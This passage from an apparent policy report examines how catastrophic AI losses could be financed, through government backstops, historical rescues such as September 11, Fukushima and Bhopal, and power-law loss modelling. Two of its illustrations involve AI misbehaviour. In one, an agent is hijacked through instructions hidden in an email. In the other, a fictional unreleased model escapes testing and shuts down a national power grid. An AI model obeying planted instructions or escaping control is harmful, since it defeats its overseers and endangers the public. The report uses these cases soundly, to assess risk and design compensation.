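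| Proposal | Trigger | Who certifies it | Cap | Losses above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | A disaster for which a covered developer is liable | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Trout and colleagues | Losses beyond the private layers | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| CSIS | A defined kind of model failure and a minimum total loss | An official named in the law | Not specified | Not specified |
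| AI Frontiers | None, since it pays no claims | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Setting the numbers is the hard part, though these are early sketches and can reasonably leave that to a legislature. A cap of $100 billion would leave most of a $1 trillion loss with whoever would bear it today, while a promise with no cap could commit taxpayers to a sum that even the United States would struggle to borrow.

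### Subsidy and moral hazard

Trout and colleagues call TRIA a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has led to moral hazard. Insurers earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, excluding captives, and paid the government nothing in advance for the risk it took on. The subsidy is smaller than it looks because, when surcharges are mandatory, policyholders as a group pay back more than the Treasury spent. But for very large losses, the Treasury can choose not to recover some of its money, so taxpayers are most exposed to the worst attacks.

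The surcharges do little for safety, because a business with good security pays the same rate as one without it. The Federal Insurance Office judges the program effective mainly because terrorism insurance is available and affordable, which doesn't show whether buildings are better protected.

A backstop for AI could be less generous. Congress has already made TRIA less generous by raising the losses needed to trigger payments, which were $50 million in 2006 and have been $200 million since 2020. Trout proposes that an AI indemnity also expire or shift more of the risk to companies over time.

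Trout's main defence is that developers already have a free backstop in effect, because everyone expects the government to help after a disaster, and that charging for this help would reduce moral hazard. This is partly right, but a formal promise may also be larger than the help people expected. If victims of a $40 billion loss now expect the government to cover a quarter of it, a guarantee to cover everything raises public spending from $10 billion to $40 billion. The fee has to be high enough to make up for the extra protection.

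The attachment point, the level of loss at which the backstop starts paying, matters even more. Like shared residual liability, a backstop that starts only after the developer has run out of money leaves the developer's reasons to be careful intact, while one that starts at a lower loss weakens them.

Under the layers CSIS describes, government payments could start at too low a level of damage. Suppose the insurance and industry pool together reach $30 billion, and Congress copies Price-Anderson by capping liability at that amount. If one of Anthropic's models then caused $100 billion of damage, taxpayers would pay $70 billion, even though the company could have paid all of it from its $131 billion of cash. The cap of around $200 billion discussed in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* avoids this problem. A law could also keep developers liable above the pool and have the government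 pay only what it could not collect from them.

Businesses that use AI might skip insurance if they expected the backstop to pay them directly. TRIA avoids this by paying only through insurers, so a business without terrorism cover gets nothing from the program. But an AI backstop that worked this way would also give nothing to bystanders, who had no chance to buy a policy, unless they could claim against somebody who was insured.

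### Arguments over the trigger

An unclear trigger can delay a payout for years, as happened after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers, who refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war. Merck won on appeal in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack and a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. CSIS warns that similar disputes could take up the first decade of an AI backstop unless the law defines the kind of failure covered, the minimum loss and the official who decides.

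Defining which failures a backstop covers will be difficult. Suppose hospitals lose their records after an AI agent follows instructions that a criminal hid in an email. The cause could be the crime, a weakness in the model or the hospitals' decision to give the agent so much access. A backstop limited to "model failure" would lead to years of argument about the cause. A trigger based only on the size of the loss and the involvement of an AI system would be simpler, but the government would then pay for more accidents in which AI played a minor part.

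Letting an official decide whether an event qualifies for the backstop avoids some lawsuits. Courts cannot review a TRIA certification, for example. But the official can also refuse or delay, and the Treasury secretary has no precedent to follow because no attack has ever been certified. Under Pool Re, if the Treasury refuses to certify an attack, a tribunal can decide whether it qualifies. An AI law could add a deadline and a similar appeal so that the backstop depends less on who holds office.

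The law also has to define a single event. Price-Anderson's limit applies to each nuclear incident, while TRIA adds up the losses from a calendar year. If a defect in an AI model causes 10,000 losses of $5 million each over eight months, they total $50 billion as one event, but each would fall far below any catastrophe threshold if counted separately. A yearly total would combine them, but the losses from a defect discovered in November could be split across two years.

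### A hundred reactors and millions of deployments

Price-Anderson works partly because reactors are easy to count. Each has a licence, a known owner and a fixed location, and the government can inspect it. Businesses run AI models in millions of places, and nobody could license or assess every deployment as the NRC does with reactors.

A scheme could instead apply only to the few companies that develop frontier models. That would make it manageable again, but would leave fewer companies to pay an assessment. Raising $15.8 billion takes $166 million from each of 95 reactors, but would take about $3.2 billion from each of five developers. Raising $100 billion would take $20 billion from each developer. Alphabet could afford that, but a younger company might not. The nuclear assessment is believable because it is small enough for most owners to survive.

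Models with downloadable weights fit neither approach well. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer cannot switch them off or see how anyone uses them. If the developer is Chinese, an American assessment may never reach it. But a backstop that excluded these models would leave victims unpaid because of a choice they probably knew nothing about.

A fixed limit per accident is also easier to justify for reactors than for AI. An accident at one plant doesn't usually damage the other 94, so their owners can keep selling electricity while they pay their assessments. But one flaw in a shared AI model could cause damage wherever customers use it. Doubling the number of deployments might double the loss, so a cap set in dollars today could cover a much smaller share of the damage within a few years. Price-Anderson's assessments rise with inflation, but an AI cap would also need to rise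 with use.

### What governments have adopted

No government appears to have adopted a backstop for catastrophic AI losses. China comes closest. It is building a national risk-reserve system for AI insurance, supported by state-controlled insurers and provincial trials, according to CSIS. The system is meant to help businesses adopt AI, and a reserve for their insurance claims does not commit the government to compensating the public after a disaster.

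In the United States, the closest official work concerns cyberattacks. By 2024 the Treasury was studying what form a federal insurance response to catastrophic cyber incidents might take, but Congress has not created one. Such a response could cover many AI losses, since hacking is one of the main ways an AI system could cause large-scale damage.

Some older promises would apply to certain AI catastrophes, so the claim that nobody has committed to pay is too strong. TRIA could cover insured losses from a terrorist attack that used AI, subject to the deductibles and the $100 billion cap. Pool Re could cover damage to commercial property from such an attack in Britain. If an AI system caused an American reactor to melt down, Price-Anderson would give victims access to $16.3 billion. It would also protect the AI developer, because the Act's insurance covers anyone liable for a nuclear accident,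 not just the plant's owner.

No American or British backstop would require the government to pay for an AI accident at a power grid, a bank or a hospital. If a faulty model caused $1 trillion of damage in such an accident, lawmakers would first have to decide whether to pay at all.

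## Public rescue decided after the event

Governments have often paid billions of dollars after a disaster for losses they had never clearly promised to cover, but the money did not always go to the victims. After the gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, most of the injured received about 50,000 rupees each.

### Airlines and families after September 11

On September 22, 2001, 11 days after the terrorist attacks on the United States, President George W. Bush signed a law that offered airlines up to $5 billion in grants and $10 billion in loan guarantees. The same law created a fund, with no spending limit, for the injured and the families of the dead.

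Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, who ran the fund, explain in *Final Report* that they estimated each victim's lost earnings, added a sum for suffering, and subtracted life insurance and some other payments. Families could apply for emergency money from December 21. By mid-2004 the fund had paid $7.049 billion for 2,880 deaths and 2,680 injuries, an average of more than $2 million for a death and nearly $400,000 for an injury.

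A family that applied to the fund gave up the right to sue over the crashes. Congress had also made suing less attractive by capping the airlines' liability at the limits of their insurance coverage, and 97% of the families of the dead chose the fund. Congress later gave aviation-security firms similar protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund of 2001*. The caps also limited how much the government could recover from these companies for what the fund had paid.

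Airlines that wanted loan guarantees had to pay fees, limit executives' pay and usually give the government a right to buy their shares. The board in charge approved about $1.6 billion of guarantees for six airlines. It turned down United, one of the largest US airlines. United filed for bankruptcy days later, in December 2002, but kept flying. By then the industry was no longer about to collapse, so the government could let one airline go bankrupt.

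The fund closed before many people who had breathed the dust in New York became ill. Congress reopened it in 2011 with a fixed budget. In February 2019, with money running short, the fund's administrators cut awards by half for pending claims and by 70% for later claims. That July, Congress agreed to pay whatever the fund needed.

### Fukushima

Japanese law made Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco) liable without limit for a nuclear accident, but required only ¥120 billion of cover for a large plant, about $1.5 billion at the time. Under the 1961 statute, the government would help an operator that owed more than its cover, as far as parliament allowed, but the statute, like the Price-Anderson Act, did not specify an amount.

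Tepco began paying evacuated households ¥1 million each in the spring of 2011, within weeks of the meltdowns, but it clearly could not pay everything it owed. In August, parliament created a public corporation to fund its payments to victims. The government gives the corporation bonds, the corporation cashes them, and Tepco passes the money on to victims. The limit on this support began at ¥5 trillion and has risen to ¥15.4 trillion. In 2012 the corporation also invested ¥1 trillion in Tepco and took just over half of the shareholder votes.

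This kept Tepco out of bankruptcy, which protected its lenders as well as the victims. Tepco and Japan's other nuclear operators have to repay the support through yearly contributions, a form of retrospective assessment whose cost falls largely on electricity customers. The operators pay no interest, so taxpayers bear the interest cost. Japan's Board of Audit estimated in 2018 that repayment could take until 2051.

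In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable for failing to prevent the Fukushima nuclear accident. By then, the government had spent a decade financing compensation for damage it was not liable for.

### Jaguar Land Rover

In late August 2025, a cyberattack forced Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's biggest carmaker, to stop production for several weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), which rates the severity of cyber events, put the British losses at £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations, including suppliers and dealers.

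JLR asked for help from UK Export Finance, a state agency that guarantees loans to exporters. On September 25 UK Export Finance (2025) told the business secretary, Peter Kyle, that the risk was acceptable and the premium would be adequate. But giving one company so much support would break the limits it had agreed with the Treasury, so it needed a written order. Kyle gave the order the next day, in the Department for Business and Trade's *UK Export Finance (UKEF) Support for Jaguar Land Rover (JLR)* (2025). On September 28 he announced the guarantee of a £1.5 billion bank loan.

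Parliament normally gets 14 sitting days' notice of such a commitment. In *UK Export Finance Contingent Liability* (McDonald, 2025), a junior minister told Parliament a month afterwards that the lack of notice was "regrettable".

The banks kept £300 million of the risk, according to Beyond the Vote (2025), a site that summarises parliamentary documents. The public carried the other £1.2 billion. JLR may not have needed the help, since it had signed a separate £2 billion loan facility on September 22 (JLR, 2025) and the guaranteed loan was still undrawn on June 30, 2026 (JLR, 2026).

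The suppliers had a harder time. Kyle argued that JLR knew its suppliers' needs best and that backing JLR was the quickest way to help them, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to the loan guarantee* (2025). But he named no specific mechanism for getting the money to smaller suppliers. Some suppliers accused ministers of misleading the public when they learned that JLR had not drawn on the loan, according to Not Ltd's *Government under fire as Jaguar Land Rover leaves £1.5bn state-backed loan untouched*.

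A year after the attack, JLR was planning up to 4,000 redundancies as it struggled with American tariffs and Chinese competitors. This time the government signalled that it would not spend public money to save the jobs, according to One News Page's *No bailouts for Jaguar Land Rover* (2026). The government was more willing to help JLR after a sudden attack than during ordinary business trouble.

### Bhopal

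In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and injured hundreds of thousands. An Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide ran the plant. India's parliament gave the government the sole right to sue for the victims. The government sued in New York, but a federal judge sent the case back to India in 1986.

India sought more than $3 billion but settled for $470 million in 1989. Indian officials eventually accepted about 570,000 claims, so an equal split would have been about $820 each before interest. Most of the injured received 25,000 rupees in the 1990s and another 25,000 after India's Supreme Court released the rest of the money in 2004, twenty years after the leak.

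In 1991 the Supreme Court upheld the settlement and said the government, as a welfare state, should cover any shortfall. It also told the government to buy medical insurance for people who might fall ill later, but the government never did. In 2010 the government added payments for deaths and the most serious injuries, and asked the court to make Union Carbide pay more. The court refused in *Union of India v. Union Carbide* (2023) and criticised the government for failing to buy the insurance.

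Of these cases, Bhopal is the strongest evidence against the prediction that governments will step in. The Indian government was under great pressure to pay, and the country's highest court had told it to cover the shortfall, yet most of the injured received little beyond their share of the settlement.

| Disaster | Time until the main public decision | Public money | What the government got in return |
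|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 | 11 days | $7 billion for victims, and up to $15 billion of grants and guarantees for airlines | Victims gave up lawsuits, and airlines paid for guarantees |
| Fukushima | Under 5 months | Up to ¥15.4 trillion for victims, through Tepco | Repayment without interest, and control of Tepco |
| JLR | About 4 weeks | A guarantee covering £1.2 billion, for the company | A premium |
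| Bhopal | More than 25 years | Extra payments for deaths and the worst injuries | Nothing |

These cases are famous, and people tend to forget disasters that governments did nothing about. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the crash cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, and Congress created no fund for them. An AI failure with losses spread thinly over thousands of businesses might also lead to no public fund, at least if the total stayed in the billions.

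### The Samaritan's dilemma

In *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975), the economist James Buchanan explained why it is hard to refuse help. If a helper would rather pay than watch someone suffer, a threat to withhold help is not believable. The other person then has less reason to avoid trouble.

Suppose a group of hospitals relies on one AI system, which has a 10% chance each year of failing and costing them $1 billion. They can prevent the loss by running a backup for $40 million a year. The game has two steps:

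1. The hospitals decide whether to run the backup.
2. If they have no backup and the system fails, the government decides whether to pay $800 million of their loss. Refusing would cost the government the equivalent of $2 billion in untreated patients, lost taxes and lost votes.

The table gives each side's average cost per year.

| | Hospitals | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |
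| No backup, and the government pays | $20 million | $80 million | $100 million |
| No backup, and the government refuses | $100 million | $200 million | $300 million |

After a failure, the government will pay $800 million to avoid a cost of $2 billion. The hospitals can predict this, so they expect failures to cost them $20 million a year. The backup costs $40 million a year, so they go without it. On average, they save $20 million a year and taxpayers lose $80 million. If the hospitals believed the government would refuse, they would expect to lose $100 million a year and would run the backup.

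The government could prove it was serious by refusing to pay once, but that would cost $1.2 billion more than paying. If every hospital ran a backup from then on, the government would save $80 million a year and recover the cost in 15 years, when few of the ministers would still be in office.

One of Buchanan's remedies was to delegate the decision to an agent instructed to refuse. UK Export Finance was in roughly that position and had agreed its limits in advance, but the minister overruled it in a day.

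But the result depends on how much refusing would cost the government. If not rescuing the hospitals cost it only $500 million, it would refuse, and the hospitals would run the backup. Refusal is therefore most believable when the victims have little political influence or the harm is hard to see.

### Evidence on charity hazard

Some studies of flood insurance support the idea that people protect themselves less when they expect help. Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Flood Insurance?*, found that federal grants to American households reduced the flood cover people bought by several thousand dollars on average. Government loans had no such effect, and the grants did not reduce the number of people who bought a policy.

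In a large American survey from the 1970s, however, the economist Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that most homeowners in areas prone to floods and earthquakes expected no federal aid, though many had no insurance. Andor, Osberghaus and Simora (2020), in *Natural Disasters and Governmental Aid*, found that households in flood-prone areas of Germany that expected aid were less likely to insure, but no less likely to take physical precautions.

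Trout lists other reasons people underinsure against catastrophes. They may round a very small chance down to zero, think they are luckier than average, or give too little weight to disasters they can't easily picture. Managers have similar biases, and many will have changed jobs before a rare disaster happens. A lack of insurance is therefore weak evidence that anyone is counting on a rescue.

The trade publication The Insurer reported that JLR had no cyber policy when it was attacked. But JLR had little reason to expect government help, since Britain had no record of rescuing companies after cyberattacks, and the retailers M&S and Co-op had borne their own losses that spring. A manufacturer deciding whether to buy a cyber policy today has more reason to expect help.

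The evidence is stronger for banks, whose lenders can charge less interest if they expect a rescue. The IMF estimated in its April 2014 *Global Financial Stability Report* that the savings were worth up to $70 billion a year to the largest American banks and up to $300 billion a year to those in the euro area. Lenders to a large AI developer could do the same, and cheaper loans might help it expand faster than its safeguards justified.

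A government may not need to help if the company responsible is rich. Trout briefly examined the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that public charity was quite limited, though the companies relied on government emergency crews. Under pressure from the White House, BP agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for victims, even though a federal statute might have capped much of its liability at $75 million. A president could put similar pressure on Alphabet, but it would achieve less with a developer that had already spent its cash.

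### The case for staying vague

A government that expects to pay could decline to say so. Central bankers call this *constructive ambiguity*. Its main advantage is that people who are unsure they will be rescued have more reason to protect themselves.

In the hospital example, this can work. If the hospitals think the chance of a rescue is 50%, going without a backup costs them an average of $60 million a year, more than the $40 million price of the backup. They would go without one only if they thought the chance of a rescue was above 75%.

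A study of floods gives this some support. Austria has a standing disaster fund that pays part of people's flood losses, while German governments have usually decided on relief after each flood. *Uncertainty of Governmental Relief and the Crowding Out of Flood Insurance* (Raschky et al., 2013) found that expected relief did more to discourage people from buying insurance in Austria, where relief was more certain, than in Germany.

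Staying vague beforehand also lets a government fit its response to the event. After September 11, the airlines needed cash within weeks, while victims' families needed income for decades. JLR needed only a government guarantee to its banks. A law written in advance might have offered all of them the wrong kind of help.

Feinberg and colleagues considered whether Congress should create a permanent fund for victims of future terrorist attacks and recommended against it. They argue that the whole nation's response to an unprecedented attack justified the September 11 fund, and that promising the same without such an event would probably be unwise. They admit that the victims of earlier attacks had much the same claim. Congress had created no such fund for the families of the 168 people killed in Oklahoma City in 1995 or for victims of the 1998 bombing of the American embassy in Kenya.

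That is a reasonable account of why Congress acted, but it gives little reason to expect a similar rescue for the victims of an AI failure that unfolds over eight months in a thousand places. They might lose as much as the September 11 families, but their losses might never prompt the same national grief.

Improvised rules can also penalise people who prepared. If two families each lost $2.5 million and one had $500,000 of life insurance, the September 11 fund would have paid the insured family $2 million and the uninsured family $2.5 million. Both would have ended with the same amount, though only one had paid premiums. Feinberg and colleagues report that this angered families, and would lean towards paying everyone the same amount next time.

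Trout argues for a formal backstop on the grounds that companies already have a free one, and that argument applies here too. The IMF's figures support it for banks. Being vague about a rescue is also least effective with the companies that matter most, because the largest can be fairly sure the government would save them. In the example, the hospitals would go without a backup if they thought a rescue was 90% likely.

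A fee would fix this if it were based on precautions. Charging hospitals without a backup more than $20 million a year would make the backup the cheaper choice, even if they were certain of a rescue. A flat fee on every hospital would raise money but wouldn't change any hospital's decision. The choice therefore depends on whether a government can tell careful companies from careless ones. If it can't yet do that for AI developers, staying vague may do less damage than a cheap guarantee, although it leaves victims with nothing to rely on.

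### The OpenAI backstop dispute

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to borrow for AI chips. Critics took this as a request for a bailout, and she said the same day that OpenAI was not seeking one. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers and that others would take the place of one that failed.

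The dispute was about who would repay OpenAI's lenders if the company could not, and nobody proposed paying people harmed by its models. A guarantee would not have helped those people indirectly either, because a government that repays a failed company's lenders normally takes over their claims. Victims would still have shared the company's remaining assets with creditors, whose total claims would be unchanged.

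OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres. He had earlier said on a podcast that the government would end up as the insurer of last resort for AI. He explained that he had meant catastrophic misuse, such as a large cyberattack on infrastructure, which only a government could deal with. He said he didn't think the government should write insurance policies for AI companies.

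One event could lead to demands for both kinds of rescue. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure, a change in regulation or disappointing profits could each set off a sudden loss of confidence in AI, which could cause a market crash. If a catastrophic failure set off the crash, victims would ask the government for compensation while lenders and shareholders asked it to save the industry.

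Sacks's refusal is believable for one developer, as the refusal to help United was, but less so for all five at once, since the United States would not let its whole airline industry fail in 2001. Trout thinks a bailout would require a large enough disaster and an industry the government considers critical, and finds that administrations of both parties increasingly see AI that way. A catastrophe could also turn the public against AI and lead to heavy regulation, which would make a bailout less likely, though angry voters might still support paying the victims.

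Some help would reach developers without anyone calling it a bailout. The government might send emergency teams to contain a runaway system, or offer the developer favourable loans and contracts afterwards. Unless the developer repaid the cost, taxpayers would bear part of the loss.

### Which governments could pay

If an AI system caused $1 trillion of damage and $900 billion of it went unpaid, the United States could probably borrow the money. The $900 billion would be about 3% of the country's yearly output, and Congress approved $2.2 trillion in a single pandemic relief act in March 2020. Borrowing would be harder if the catastrophe also damaged the economy or the bond market.

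The same sum would be more than a fifth of Britain's yearly output. Britain would need to cover only its own losses, but it could not count on much tax from AI developers to help pay for them, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

Ireland's government took on more than it could afford when it guaranteed its banks' debts in 2008. It spent about €64 billion rescuing them, and in 2010 it needed €67.5 billion of loans from European governments and the IMF. Jamaica, even with its layers of disaster finance, had to leave most of Hurricane Melissa's cost to households and businesses. A poor country that suffered a serious AI failure would have to do the same or appeal for foreign aid.

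### Victims abroad

The September 11 fund paid foreigners as well as Americans. The victims included citizens or permanent residents of 66 other countries, and the fund opened an office in London to help with claims. Foreign victims qualified because they had been at the scene of the attacks. People hurt at the American embassy in Nairobi had not been on American soil, and the fund gave them nothing. An AI model running in Virginia could also harm people in Nairobi, and an American fund with similar eligibility rules would exclude them.

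A government under financial strain is especially likely to put its own residents first. When Iceland's largest banks failed in 2008, the government protected deposits in Iceland but not those of British and Dutch savers in Icesave, an online service of one of the banks. Britain and the Netherlands paid their own savers and asked Iceland to reimburse them. Icelandic voters rejected repayment deals in two referendums, and in 2013 the court of the European Free Trade Association ruled that Iceland had not broken the law. The failed bank's assets eventually covered the debt, but a failed AI developer might not have enough assets to do the same.

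Countries have agreed to share some nuclear losses across borders. Under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which took effect in 2015, members contribute to an international fund after a serious accident. Half of the fund is reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened. The United States and Japan have joined. Governments have made no similar agreement for AI.

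Without one, a rescue could leave foreign victims worse off than no rescue. Suppose an American developer with $131 billion in cash causes $100 billion of damage, $60 billion of it abroad. If courts held it liable and other creditors made no claims, it could pay everyone in full. But suppose Congress, fearing for the industry, copies the airline law. It caps the developer's liability at $20 billion and creates a public fund for people harmed in the United States, who give up their lawsuits in return. The fund pays the domestic victims their $40 billion, and the foreign victims share $20 billion, or about 33 cents on the dollar. If American courts sent the foreign victims' cases to courts in their home countries, as happened after Bhopal, the victims might collect even less.

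## Three AI losses traced through the layers

The size of an AI loss can affect both who owes money for it and whether they can pay. In the three examples traced here, the events, the companies and most of the sums are fictional, but the legal rules are those of the United States in late 2026.

### Under today's arrangements

A payroll company lets an AI agent approve wage payments for thousands of small businesses. A criminal tricks the agent into sending $900 million of the clients' money abroad, and nobody recovers it. Landlords and shops that depend on the unpaid workers lose another $100 million, which brings the total to $1 billion.

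The payroll company owes its clients the $900 million under its contracts. Its specialist AI policy pays $50 million, and its other policies exclude AI losses. The model's developer pays $10 million, because its contract limits its liability to a year's fees. Selling everything the payroll company owns raises $340 million. The clients share $400 million, or 44 cents on the dollar, and the other $500 million is unfunded. The landlords and shops have no contract with the company, and courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so their $100 million loss is unallocated.

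Now suppose a developer with $100 billion in cash releases a faulty update that corrupts records at 10,000 firms. It costs each firm $5 million, or $50 billion in all. Each firm pays the developer $200,000 a year, and its contract caps damages at that amount. The developer therefore owes only $2 billion, although it has enough cash to cover the whole loss. Half of the firms have insurance that excludes AI losses. The other half have silent cover, which pays them an average of $2 million each, or $10 billion in total. The firms bear the remaining $38 billion, which is unallocated unless a court sets the contracts aside.

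In the $1 trillion loss, the same developer is testing an unreleased model when it escapes and shuts down the power grid across much of the country for weeks. About 20,000 people die. Property damage, injuries and claims by the families of the dead come to $400 billion, and businesses and workers lose $600 billion in income.

If the victims can prove that the developer was careless, it owes them $400 billion but can pay only $100 billion, leaving $300 billion unfunded. Businesses' own insurance replaces $50 billion of the lost income, and the other $550 billion is unallocated. The deaths are uncompensable. If the victims can't prove carelessness, the developer keeps its $100 billion and the unallocated loss rises to $950 billion.

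No federal program would have to pay in any of these cases, because none of them is an act of terrorism or a nuclear accident.

### Under a full proposed tower

Trout and colleagues draw a tower of cover for AI catastrophes but describe its proportions as illustrative, so the sums here come partly from other proposals and partly from guesswork. Suppose Congress makes frontier developers strictly liable whenever a failure of their model costs more than $1 billion. The liability includes lost income, and contracts cannot limit it. The money then comes from six places in turn:

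1. Compulsory insurance pays the first $2 billion.
2. Catastrophe bonds pay the next $3 billion, which is the low end of what AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow to.
3. An industry pool pays the next $20 billion, in line with the "low tens of billions" in the CSIS plan.
4. The developer pays up to $100 billion from its own cash.
5. Its rivals pay up to $100 billion under shared residual liability.
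6. The government pays up to $100 billion, a figure borrowed from the cap on the terrorism program.

The tower runs out at $325 billion.

The payroll theft comes to exactly $1 billion, so it does not pass the threshold and the tower pays nothing. One more dollar of loss would move the whole bill to the developer, giving lawyers a strong reason to fight over how to measure the damage. Better insurance for deployers could still help. If the payroll company held a $900 million policy that covered the theft, its clients would get all their money back, though the landlords and shops would still get nothing. A company with $340 million of its own has little reason to insure losses far above that, so its clients would have to insist on such a policy. That is realistic, since CSIS notes that businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers who can't prove they have the relevant cover.

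The tower covers the full loss from the faulty update, with $25 billion from insurance, bonds and the pool and $25 billion from the developer. Most of the improvement comes from the change in liability, because the developer could have paid the whole sum in cash without the new layers. Those layers would matter much more if the developer had only $5 billion. If the developer's cash were used before the pool, the developer would pay $45 billion and have more reason to be careful.

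The blackout exhausts all six layers. Businesses' own insurance pays another $50 billion, assuming those insurers are repaid only after the victims. The remaining $625 billion is unfunded, though all of it is allocated, because the law has made the developer liable for the entire loss. If the blackout also halved what the developer and its rivals could pay, the victims would receive $100 billion less.

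| Loss | Arrangements | Who owes | Paid | Unfunded | Unallocated | Uncompensable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion: payroll theft | Today | Payroll company and its insurer; developer up to its cap | $400 million | $500 million | $100 million | None |
| | Full tower, with better deployer insurance | Payroll company and its insurer | $900 million | $0 | $100 million | None |
| $50 billion: faulty update | Today | Developer up to its caps, and firms' insurers | $12 billion | $0 | $38 billion | None |
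| | Full tower | Developer, with its insurance, bonds and pool | $50 billion | $0 | $0 | None |
| $1 trillion: blackout | Today | Developer, if careless, and businesses' insurers | $150 billion | $300 billion | $550 billion | 20,000 deaths |
| | Full tower | Developer and the other layers up to their limits, and businesses' insurers | $375 billion | $625 billion | $0 | 20,000 deaths |

The tower raises the total payment to the blackout's victims by $225 billion. It also gives them a legal claim to the rest, but nobody has the money to pay it.

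### Why a taller tower may not be enough

Congress could raise the limits, but how much that would help depends on how quickly the odds fall as losses grow. Suppose AI losses above some threshold T follow a *power law*. The chance that one of these losses exceeds a larger amount x is then

**(T / x)^a**

The exponent a controls how fast the odds of a loss fall as its size grows. A loss ten times as large is 100 times as rare if a is 2, but only about 16 times as rare if a is 1.2.

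Expected loss is again an area under the loss exceedance curve. When a is greater than 1, the area above a limit M, as a share of the whole area above T, is

**(M / T)^(1 − a)**

A tower that reaches 100 times the threshold therefore leaves a fraction 100^(1 − a) of the expected loss above it. The table uses a threshold of $1 billion.

| Exponent a | Expected loss above a $100 billion limit | Expected loss above a $1 trillion limit |
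|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 63% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 40% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.1% |

With an exponent of 2, the $100 billion tower covers nearly all of the expected loss. If the exponent is 1.2, even a $1 trillion tower leaves a quarter of the expected loss uncovered. Reducing the uncovered share to 1% would take a limit of $10 quintillion, tens of thousands of times the world's annual economic output.

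The formula breaks down if a is 1 or less, because the average loss is then infinite (Chen and Wang, 2024, *Infinite-mean models in risk management*). Real losses can't be infinite, since the world's wealth is finite, so the modeller has to set a maximum loss, and the answer depends heavily on that choice. For example, with an exponent of 0.74, 88% of the expected loss above $1 billion lies beyond the $100 billion limit if the maximum is $100 trillion, and 77% does if it is $10 trillion.

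### What the exponent might be

Nobody knows the exponent for AI, because there are no AI catastrophes to measure. The 0.74 comes from cyber insurance, probably the closest available evidence. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that had hit more than one organisation. An event ten times as large was only about 5.5 times as rare.

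They then extrapolated to an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data, which they valued at $200 billion. Their models' estimates averaged one such event every 206 years, but the standard deviation was 621 years, so the figure is very rough. They also measured size by the number of victims, because the claims did not show each event's full economic cost. A lognormal curve, under which extreme losses would be much rarer, fitted the data about as well as the power law.

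Henderson and colleagues find their result reassuring because the world has had two natural disasters costing over $200 billion in the past 20 years. Insurers typically pay only part of the cost of such disasters, so the result is less reassuring for victims.

Other studies disagree about whether the exponent for cyber losses is above or below 1. Chen and Wang cite estimates of 0.6 to 0.7, and *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found that losses between 2008 and 2020 mostly had an infinite mean. But *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) used a different database, put the exponent between 1 and 2, and concluded that cyber risk as a whole is insurable.

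The difference matters for pooling as well as for limits. Chen and Wang warn that many familiar results about risk fail or reverse when the average is infinite. Suppose five developers share all their catastrophe losses equally, and the losses are independent. For very large sums, each member's chance of owing more than a given amount changes by a factor of 5^(1 − a), where a is the exponent. Pooling cuts that chance by about 28% when the exponent is 1.2 but raises it by 52% when the exponent is 0.74. In the second case, each member shares in five companies' catastrophes instead of one. A catastrophe must be five times as large to cost each member the same as before, but one that large is only 3.3 times as rare. A mutual could protect its members by capping what it pays, but the victims would then bear the excess.

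### Published catastrophe estimates

Insurers have begun to list possible AI disasters. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market in London, includes the failure of AI safety systems in power generation and a systemic failure of automated vehicles among the possible disasters. CyberCube (2026), a risk analytics company, has grouped AI losses into six families of events. Putting dollar amounts on such events is harder, and AI Frontiers reports that existing war games about frontier AI do not produce systematic estimates of total losses.

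Cyber scenarios give some idea of scale. A study cited by Henderson and colleagues modelled six extreme cyberattacks and estimated losses of between $0.7 billion and $35 billion. In *Business Blackout* (2015), Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge imagined malware cutting off power to 93 million Americans. They estimated an economic cost of $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, and insured losses of about $21 billion to $71 billion. The $50 billion of business insurance in this report's fictional blackout is therefore plausible.

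Lloyd's published a larger scenario in 2023, in which a cyberattack disrupts the world's payment systems. The world economy loses between $2.2 trillion and $16 trillion over five years, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion.

| Event | Estimated loss | Real or modelled? |
|---|---|---|
| Outage at a major technology provider, November 2025 | $5 billion to $15 billion | Real |
| Six extreme cyberattacks | $0.7 billion to $35 billion | Modelled |
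| Event 100 times the largest of 2020 to 2024 | $200 billion | Extrapolated |
| *Business Blackout* | $243 billion to more than $1 trillion | Modelled |
| Attack on payment systems | $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion over five years | Modelled |

The estimate for the real outage shows that a failure at one supplier can already cause a loss well above the $1 billion in the payroll example. It comes from Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

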